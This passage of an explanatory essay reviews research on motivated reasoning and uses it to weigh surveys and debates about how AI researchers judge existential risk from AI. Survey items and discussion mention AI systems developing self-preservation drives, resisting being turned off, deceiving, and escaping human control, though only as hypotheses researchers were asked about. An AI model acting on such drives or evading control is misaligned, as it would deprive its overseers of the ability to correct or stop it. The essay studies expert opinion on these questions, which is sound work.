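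The claim about numeracy depends on the difference between the two gaps, which is 20 points with a margin of error of 16. The true difference could be as small as 4 points or as large as 36, so the estimate needs replication.

### The replications

Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning overall, but more numerate people were not more biased. Kahan told them in e-mails, reprinted in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that it was misleading to say they had failed to replicate his result, because their study had a different number of participants and a different spread of numeracy and ideology. He also complained more generally about people who announce failed replications from "massively underpowered" studies, meaning studies too small to detect the effect reliably.

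The objection is serious because testing whether a bias grows with numeracy requires many highly numerate people on both political sides, and small convenience samples may not include enough of them. Kahan and Peters also published their own replication in 2017, with results similar to the original.

Later teams used larger samples and preregistered their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they saw the data. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, did not clearly reproduce the effect. Some researchers call their result a failed replication, while others call it mixed. In a Swedish study about refugees and crime, Lind and colleagues found that numerate participants were less biased than others, the opposite of Kahan's effect.

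Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, sought to answer Kahan's objection directly. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. Each participant received a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the same numbers as the original study.

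Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate participants also did better, and numeracy helped them just as much when the right answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the pattern was even reversed, with the less numerate half about 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them and the more numerate half only about 2 points more accurate. That reversal could be chance and is less secure than the result across all five topics, because only about a fifth of the sample saw the gun-control table, which is probably fewer people than saw it in Kahan's study.

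Stagnaro and colleagues also list earlier attempts by independent teams: one, in Australia, reproduced the numeracy effect, six papers did not, and three, including Persson's, had mixed results. The most reasonable reading is that political identity has a modest effect on how people read a table, and that numeracy does not usually make it worse. This weakens Kahan's prediction that the best reasoners will be the most divided. Numeracy may still not protect people from bias, because the average bias in Stagnaro's sample was as large among numerate people as among the rest.

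### Motives or prior beliefs?

Experimenters can randomly assign which table people see, but not their political identity. Democrats and Republicans already differ in what they believe about guns, whom they trust and what they have read. A gap between them may therefore come from these differences rather than from a wish to stay in good standing with a group. Druckman and McGrath make this argument about research on climate change.

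Prior beliefs can affect how carefully a person checks an answer, even in the table experiment, where participants have to say what the numbers show, not whether gun bans work, and the correct answer is the same whatever they believe about guns. Someone who gets a surprising answer from a calculator will probably enter the figures again, while someone who gets the expected answer will not. This habit saves effort and catches many mistakes, but it leads to more errors when the correct answer is a surprise. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical critique, examines the same gap in the theory, namely how exactly motivation is supposed to produce the numeracy effect.

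Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to separate the influence of political identity from that of prior beliefs. In three studies, they measured what participants already believed about the facts and controlled for it. Political identity still affected participants' reasoning. More sophisticated reasoners were no more subject to this effect, but they tended to rely more on their prior beliefs. That reliance may explain some of the evidence that seemed to show them defending their group.

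Stagnaro and colleagues also adjusted for prior beliefs. They found that people were still 8 points more accurate when the right answer suited their political identity, and a further 6 points more accurate when it agreed with what they already believed. This is some of the better evidence that identity has an effect of its own, but it is not conclusive, because a short questionnaire cannot record everything a person believes. For example, a conservative may doubt gun control for reasons the questions missed, and the effect of those reasons will then look like an effect of identity.

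The problem is worse with AI researchers. Their prior beliefs about neural networks are detailed and technical, and often come from years of private experience, so a few survey questions would capture even less of them.

### A test that opponents designed together

Psychologists who study political bias have their own biases and can choose methods that favour their theories. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by having opponents design one study together. Some of the team had argued that conservatives are especially reluctant to change their minds, others that left and right are equally reluctant, and others that people at both extremes are especially reluctant. A moderator who had not published first-authored work in favour of any of these views analysed the data.

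The opponents listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and rejected every one that any of them thought flawed. The only one left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it. They also tested possible statements on 2,012 people to choose pairs that balanced each other politically. For example, they paired the statement that Republicans are more intolerant of other ethnic groups with the statement that Democrats are more intolerant of other political opinions.

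In two studies with a total of 6,181 Americans, participants rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence that supported it, and rated it again. In the first study, the evidence was a single sentence that attributed the finding to a university. In the second, it looked like a blog post.

Depending on the statement, between 54 and 68 per cent of participants moved towards the evidence and between 11 and 25 per cent moved away from it. In the first study, liberals raised their ratings by an average of 20 points and conservatives by 18. In the second, the averages were 15 and 13. People with more extreme politics moved slightly less than moderates, by at most about 1.5 points per standard deviation of extremism.

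These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans simply reject unwelcome evidence. But the averages combine people who liked a statement with people who disliked it, and some participants may have raised their ratings because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. The study also compared political groups' flexibility without a standard for how much people should change their ratings, so it cannot show whether group loyalty makes any group less flexible than it should be.

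Stable differences between individuals accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how far people changed their views, and ideology explained very little of it. By analogy, whether a researcher is very worried or very sceptical about AI may not predict well how they will respond to a new result.

Bowes and colleagues agreed on the size and direction of every effect. They still expected scholars on both sides of the debate to find reasonably strong support in the results, whether those scholars think conservatives are more rigid or think liberals and conservatives are equally rigid. Experts can apparently see the same small difference and disagree about whether it matters.

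### Judges and lawyers

The best experiment on whether professional training protects people from identity-protective reasoning comes from law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to decide how a statute applied to an invented case.

In one case, participants had to decide whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. Some participants learned that the containers belonged to a group that helped illegal immigrants, and others that they belonged to workers building a border fence. The legal question was the same in both versions. A second case used abortion in a similar way.

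Members of the public tended to decide according to their cultural values, so their verdict on the water containers depended on who had left them. Law students did much the same, though slightly less. The values of judges and lawyers had no detectable effect on their decisions, even though judges were divided along cultural lines on climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, just as the public was.

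Kahan attributes the judges' and lawyers' resistance to partisan reasoning on legal problems to professional judgement. The comparison with students supports this, because students have chosen the law but have not yet practised it. But nobody followed the students through their careers, so the difference may instead arise because those who reason in a partisan way are less likely to become judges.

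The cases also had answers that trained lawyers could largely agree on, unlike many real disputes. Sunstein and colleagues (2006), in *Are Judges Political?*, examined thousands of votes in American federal courts of appeals and found that, in many areas of law, judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted differently from those appointed by Republicans. Training may remove the influence of values only on questions that a profession has a settled method for answering.

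### Scientists who judge risks and results

Surveys of scientists find that their views of risk vary with their employer. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public. Toxicologists who worked in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities or government did. Toxicologists were also sharply split over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. This split closely resembles the dispute about AI, in which researchers have to infer how future systems will behave from experiments on weaker ones.

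In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented, which is a difference in values. Within any field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants.

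The surveys show that scientific training does not bring specialists to the same view of a risk, even within their own subject. Neither survey shows why employers matter. Self-selection, pay, loyalty to colleagues and access to private data are possible reasons, as they are at AI laboratories.

Experiments on how scientists judge research are more direct. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript that described the same procedure but reported different results. Reviewers were much harsher when the results went against their theoretical perspective. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) asked parapsychologists and their critics to assess research reports, and each side rated reports more highly when they agreed with its views. The effect was larger for broad judgments, such as the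 overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly.

Koehler pointed out that some of this bias may be defensible, since a surprising result is more likely to come from a bad experiment. His finding about specific questions suggests that two AI researchers who disagree about whether a paper on deceptive models is any good may still agree about whether its test could distinguish deception from error.

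Scientists produce evidence as well as judge it, and their opinions can affect what they produce. In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2024) used an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Together they estimated 1,253 statistical models, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

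Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduced support. They did not need to falsify anything to reach different results, because they chose different countries, years, variables and statistical methods, and a social scientist might defend each choice. Other participants who reviewed the methods without knowing whose they were gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side.

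The effect of ideology is easy to exaggerate. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Breznau and colleagues (2022) found that the researchers' beliefs and expertise explained very little of the variation between results. Over 95 per cent of it remained unexplained even after they had coded the decisions each team made. The two analyses are compatible, because views on immigration can shift the average result even if other factors cause most of the variation. Few social scientists want tougher immigration laws, so one end of the comparison depends on a small number of teams. A researcher may also oppose immigration because of earlier evidence about its effects, so the link between opinion and result need not come from political loyalty.

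### Would training protect forecasts about AI?

None of these experiments tested AI researchers, but the table experiment would be easy to adapt for them. Half the participants could see figures presented as results from a drug trial, and the other half could see the same figures presented as results from a test of whether safety training makes models less deceptive. If worried researchers and sceptics read the drug table equally well but made different mistakes with the safety table, the topic would be distorting their reasoning. To find out whether the cause was group loyalty or prior belief, the experimenter would also have to record participants' beliefs in advance and vary how strongly the task reminded them of their group.

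Judges and lawyers resisted the influence of their own values when they applied a shared method to a familiar kind of problem. AI researchers have shared methods too, for instance for checking whether a benchmark score is genuine or an experiment has a proper control. Their training probably protects them reasonably well from that influence on these questions, although Mahoney's study of reviewers shows that it may not protect them completely.

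Forecasting human extinction is a different kind of task because nobody can learn it from earlier cases. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that people acquire reliable professional intuition only if their environment is regular enough to learn from and they can learn it through practice and feedback. The two psychologists had disagreed throughout their careers about whether to trust expert intuition, but they agreed on this. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, since they find out the next day whether it rained.

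Long-range political forecasts are somewhat closer to AI researchers' judgments about catastrophic risk. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected predictions from 284 specialists over about two decades and found that many did little better than simple rules, such as assuming that things would stay the same. The least accurate tended to explain events by one big idea, and they did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field. Their knowledge seemed to help them argue for the idea. This looks much like what Kahan expects of skilled partisans, but attachment to a theory can produce it without loyalty to a group.

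Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that the analysts' probabilities closely matched how often the events happened. The analysts' errors were mostly due to underconfidence, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Managers reviewed the analysts' judgements, and the forecasts were about events that could later be clearly judged to have happened or not.

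AI researchers make some forecasts of that kind, such as what score a model will reach by next year, and experience should improve them. It is doubtful that this skill carries over to estimating the chance that an AGI would escape human control. An accurate record on benchmarks is a reason to trust a researcher's view of how fast capabilities are growing, but the chance of escape depends on how a system that does not yet exist would behave. Researchers have to extrapolate to that system from existing ones, much as toxicologists extrapolate from mice to humans.

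## Surveys of AI researchers

Field studied which beliefs about AI risk go together and concluded that AI experts hold one of two world views, seeing AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that may escape their control. Other teams have surveyed thousands of researchers but mostly report totals for the whole sample. Totals are good evidence of how common a belief is but poor evidence of which beliefs go together, although comparing them can sometimes rule out a very tight cluster.

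### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the project.

Field transcribed 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. Field then used a language model to extract the experts' objections and reworked the most common into nine survey statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and the average rating in each profession.

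| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
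| People can always turn off a misbehaving AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were the only profession to lean towards the scaling view. Financial interests could explain why people in industry were the most likely to think the risks overstated, but not why they were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

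The averages for safety researchers come from very few people. Field reports that they made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, or about ten people out of 111. But the percentages for the professions fit a total of 86 people better, and all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if only seven had answered. If one of those seven had rated the scaling statement 1 instead of 5, their average would have dropped from 3.57 to 3.0, which is neutral. Most of them also came from the same fellowship, so they had chosen the same subject and probably knew one another.

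The two world views come from a diagram of correlations between answers. On the "tool" side, people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that a misbehaving AI can always be turned off. On the "agent" side, people who expected self-preservation drives to emerge tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents on the tool side also wanted AGI to be built sooner than those on the agent side did.

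The diagram is weaker evidence for two camps than it appears. Field drew it from the five of the nine statements with the strongest correlations, and linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. With 111 respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.25 runs from about 0.07 to 0.42.

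Some of the links also follow from what the statements mean, so group loyalty isn't needed to explain them. Anyone who expects AIs to develop self-preservation drives should doubt that they will be tools without goals, and anyone who thinks an off switch will always work has good reason to think the risks are overstated.

Field also did not sort the respondents into groups. Correlated answers can come from two separate camps or from people spread evenly between very worried and not worried at all, just as height and weight are correlated even though people don't fall into two distinct sizes. The totals suggest that many respondents were in the middle. Since 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that these risks are overstated, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both.

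The diagram omits the scaling statement, and the timing question asked when respondents wanted AGI, not when they expected it. The diagram is therefore no evidence that people who expect AGI from existing methods are more likely to fear it. Given the totals, at least half of the respondents must have agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe without agreeing that existing methods can produce AGI. Those who accept the scaling view may still be more worried on average.

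In another survey, conducted in early 2025, 76 per cent of the 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who responded thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Both surveys came before the models of 2026, so the same people might answer quite differently now.

Views on whether AIs deserve moral concern barely correlated with the other beliefs in Field's survey. If worrying about AI signaled membership in a community with its own views on machine minds, worried respondents should also have been more inclined to grant AIs moral status. The seven safety researchers were more inclined to do so, by about a point, but the pattern was too weak to show in the full sample.

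### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. All respondents knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Field writes in the abstract that 21 per cent had heard of it, but that figure is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Only 8 per cent knew that much about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

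Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15 per cent thought people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But only about a quarter of the sample knew the term that well, so the 15 per cent is three or four people.

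Field suggests that ignorance explains much of the scepticism, and that sceptics might worry more if they knew the research. Some probably would. A computer-vision specialist who knows the idea of AI catastrophe only from films has never heard the argument from instrumental convergence, and so has not rejected it.

Selection could produce the same correlation, since people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety or work in it. The few safety researchers in the sample may account for much of the effect. If they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, the correlation would be roughly −0.16 even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among the other respondents.

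Identity could also affect who knows the vocabulary of AI safety, which developed in a small community. Yudkowsky introduced coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, long before most machine-learning researchers took an interest in such questions. A researcher who regards that community as cranks may never open its papers, while a newcomer who wants to belong will learn its terms. Knowing the vocabulary would then partly reflect which group a person identifies with. This effect is hard to distinguish from selection when a survey questions people only once.

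An experiment can give better evidence, and Field included a small one. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four passages assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology: a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

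Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but Field found no reliable difference in effect between the warnings and the *Wired* article. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have worried people more. Field takes this as a sign that the two world views are robust, and suggests that people may be defensive.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The passages were also short and contained little new evidence. An unbiased reader who had already considered Russell's argument would have no reason to change their mind after rereading it. Readers liked Russell's passage best, perhaps because they trust warnings from a member of their own profession, or just because it was the best argued.

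### Guessing what colleagues believe

People who want to fit in can only follow the opinions they think their colleagues hold, and researchers can be badly wrong about these. In 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing for their own opinions and to guess how many colleagues shared them. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents had guessed, on average, that 47 per cent would.

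The survey took place a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so its percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The finding that researchers overestimated support for the scaling view is more instructive. Enthusiasts for scaling may have been more vocal than their colleagues or worked at the best-known laboratories. A young researcher who adopted the scaling view to fit in would have been joining a small minority.

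Improve the News' *Survey*, a news digest, reports that 36 per cent of researchers feared a "nuclear level" AI catastrophe. That is more than twice the share who accepted the strong claim about scaling. More than half of those who feared a catastrophe therefore did not accept the claim, even if everyone who accepted it feared one. The claim was extreme and covered only language problems, so agreement with a milder version might have matched these fears more closely.

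### The 5 per cent figure

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. The median respondent's estimate, the best-known in this debate, was a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

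Respondents' answers varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean answer to the same question was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

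Many of these researchers see both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes as possible. In the survey by Grace's team, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these net optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 59 per cent of the net pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones. If beliefs about AI were mainly signs of group membership, one would expect fewer people to hold such mixed views, although the probability itself could also be such a sign, with "5 per cent" common in one group and "50 per cent" in another.

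The team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first was about future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment. The second specified people's inability to control AI as the cause, and the third added a 100-year limit to the first. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives medians of 5, 10 and 5 per cent, respectively.

The 10 per cent figure is odd because any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Perhaps naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The versions of the question were assigned at random, so neither evidence nor group loyalty can explain the difference.

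Question wording also affected the dates respondents gave. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The second date is 69 years later, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

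A third comparison uses conditional estimates, which can help separate fear from expectations about timing. Respondents were asked to assume that machines better than people at every task would one day exist, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The average for "extremely bad" was 9 per cent, but the average for extinction or disempowerment, without that assumption, was 16.2 per cent. If very capable machines make catastrophe more likely, assuming that they exist should have raised the figure. People probably think differently when they divide a total among five options than when they write down a single number.

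Worried researchers at a laboratory and sceptical ones in a university department could appear to disagree simply because surveys asked them different questions. Small differences between surveys are weak evidence about the people surveyed.

Another possible objection to the median of 5 per cent is that people unused to probabilities write "5" when they mean "almost never". In one 2023 study, researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction came out nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001 per cent and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5, and that the objection doesn't explain the many answers of 10 per cent and above. The reply is persuasive about respondents who gave high figures but less so about the median, since someone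 with no settled opinion could well choose 5 to mean "unlikely, but I don't know".

### Earlier dates without greater fear

Comparing survey rounds gives a rough test of whether researchers become more fearful when they expect AGI sooner. The 2022 and 2023 rounds were fourteen months apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. Between them, the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades, according to AI Impacts. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5 per cent.

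If researchers generally thought that an early AGI would be much more dangerous than a late one, the median should have risen. People's preference for round numbers may have hidden a rise, since someone whose estimate moved from 4 to 6 per cent could answer "5" both times. The 2023 round also covered six publication venues, up from two in the previous round. Still, researchers' expectations changed a lot while their level of fear changed little or not at all, which suggests that the two beliefs are only weakly linked across the field as a whole.

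Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents did, and gave higher median chances of extinction or disempowerment. The safety community is centred in California and England, so many of these researchers have probably had little contact with it. Their answers are therefore some evidence that early dates and greater fear go together because the ideas are connected, and not because the pairing spread from one social circle. The evidence is thin, because a difference between two large groups does not show that the same individuals hold both beliefs.

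AI Impacts also has evidence about Field's link between familiarity and worry. Researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else. Those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the difference should have been larger. However, people who have thought a lot about the subject may not have read the research on it, and those who have thought about it for years include both committed sceptics and committed worriers.

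### Who answers, and who pays

Critics have argued that AI Impacts' results lean towards alarm. Its funders include Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support efforts to reduce existential risk from AI. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He declined an invitation to take part after reading them. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

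Dietterich objected in particular to questions that require people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. He is right that a news report should mention the assumption. But a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible can still estimate how dangerous they would be if they existed.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against extinction risk and that opinions at AI Impacts vary more than people think. Her group says it has little reason to please funders because money for this kind of work is easy to find. Neither point rules out an unconscious influence on which questions the team thought worth asking. Much of the dispute is over whether to trust the people who produced the evidence, as with the factions in Weatherall and O'Connor's model.

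Self-selection is a more serious problem than sponsorship, and an audience survey shows how large its effect can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how people attending a Harvard event on the subject answered a version of AI Impacts' question. Their average before the event began was 50.5 per cent, compared with the researchers' 16.2 per cent. Some of the difference comes from changes in the wording and answer format and from more than two years of progress in AI, but people who attend an event about extinction are likely to be worried about it already.

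AI Impacts tried to keep researchers' views on AI risk from affecting who responded. It invited everyone it could reach who had published at the six venues, about 20,000 people, and the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". It also offered payment and sent reminders. Of the 15 per cent who answered any questions, 95 per cent reached the last page, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. In 2022, it also tried invitations with different logos, including one from an institute known for its concerns about AI, and saw no clear effect on who replied.

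The best evidence from AI Impacts is the median of 5 per cent among respondents who had given the subject little thought, since people deeply worried about AI cannot have produced that figure. AI Impacts also found that only about 10 per cent of all respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many safety researchers can have taken part.

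The views of the other 85 per cent are unknown. Some may not have taken part for the same reasons as Dietterich. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics specialist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not do extra work for strangers. She also complained that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics, where people tend to worry about discrimination and privacy. The bias may also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

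About half of the 2,778 published AI researchers who responded to the AI Impacts survey, or roughly 1,400 people, put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 per cent or more. At least 7 per cent of everyone AI Impacts contacted therefore held this view, even if none of the non-respondents did. The worry extends beyond a small circle of campaigners, but the survey can't show exactly how common it is.

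### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

A team at University College London reached what looks like the opposite result when it asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 answers by hand and found that only 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9, misinformation with 8.8 and jobs with 7.1.

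The number depends on how one sorts the answers. Karanam counted alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0) separately from existential risk. One answer under "safety" was that AGI is approaching and we are not ready. Adding these four categories to existential risk gives 12 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is still a small minority, but more than three times the headline figure.

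Sampling may matter as well. AI Impacts, which has a survey of its own to defend, points out that only 4 per cent of the people the London team approached took part, and that the team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. But even with perfect samples, the two results would be compatible, because a person's greatest worry is a different thing from a probability. Imagine 100 researchers with these opinions:

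| Researchers | Chance of existential catastrophe | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | Something else |
| 20 | 5% | Something else |
| 37 | 30% | Something else |
| 3 | 90% | Existential catastrophe |

The median estimate among the 100 is 5 per cent, the average is 15.2 per cent, and 40 of them give at least a 10 per cent chance. All three numbers are close to those from AI Impacts' survey. Yet only three would name existential catastrophe in answer to the London question.

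The answers in the first two rows are easy to understand, since someone can think extinction 5 per cent likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 37 people in the third row are more puzzling, because few people would worry more about a lesser harm than about a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. They may expect the catastrophe to come long after their own lifetimes, or they may not take their own estimates very seriously. They may also have in mind a kind of permanent disempowerment that Karanam would have put under another heading, such as the concentration of power in a few companies.

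Researchers may give a number when asked, even if the belief plays little part in how they think about their work. Kahan's theory concerns beliefs that people care about and feel they must defend. By that standard, the London answers suggest that existential risk is a matter of identity for at most a small part of the field, although that part may include many of the people who argue about it in public.

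The London survey also provides a rough check on financial motives. About the same share of researchers in universities and in industry named existential risk. Researchers' views seem to have varied more by employer on a question that affected companies financially. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25 per cent of industry researchers thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20 per cent of the British public. Academics were even more likely than the public to want companies to get permission from the original creators. If self-interest strongly shaped beliefs about catastrophe, a gap between industry and universities should have appeared on existential risk too.

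### Catastrophe by a lower standard

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, obtained much more alarming estimates from 272 experts. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the panel judged how much harm each of 24 risks would do within five years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

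A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, and a single very destructive hurricane can cost that much. These figures therefore do not measure P(doom), since an expert could give a 20 per cent chance of such a loss from cyberattacks and still think human extinction almost impossible.

The form of the question may also have raised the numbers. Experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and someone with no idea what to expect might put 20 per cent on each. Suppose, too, that the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

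1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85 per cent.

The risks overlap considerably, so the experts may not have believed anything so extreme. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

Reading other people's reasons can correct misunderstandings, and anonymity removes some of the pressure to agree with famous colleagues. But after the first round, the experts' answers are no longer independent. If the answers converge, an outsider cannot tell from the final numbers whether the experts learned from a good argument or followed the majority.

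The panel's list of the most severe risks includes false information and the concentration of power as well as dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons, so it spans the division people often draw between present harms and future catastrophe. The same experts may worry about both kinds of harm, or two camps may each have rated their own concerns highly. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check whether the experts who rated false information highly also rated dangerous capabilities highly.

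Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. People can want this because they fear extinction, but also because they fear job losses or distrust the companies. In Field's survey, wanting AGI to arrive later was among the strongest correlates of concern about catastrophe. Support for a slowdown may since have spread to researchers with quite different reasons.

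## Structured debates between the concerned and the sceptical

Debates can show whether researchers change their minds, which a single survey cannot do. If researchers disagree because they have heard different arguments, their estimates should move closer after weeks of discussing those arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, organised two long debates between people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who doubt one will happen, and the participants' estimates hardly changed. Group loyalty could explain this, but so could several kinds of honest disagreement.

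### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI or in other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Over four stages, the participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and refined both in teams.

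The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others' forecasts best got the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued reasons, so participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

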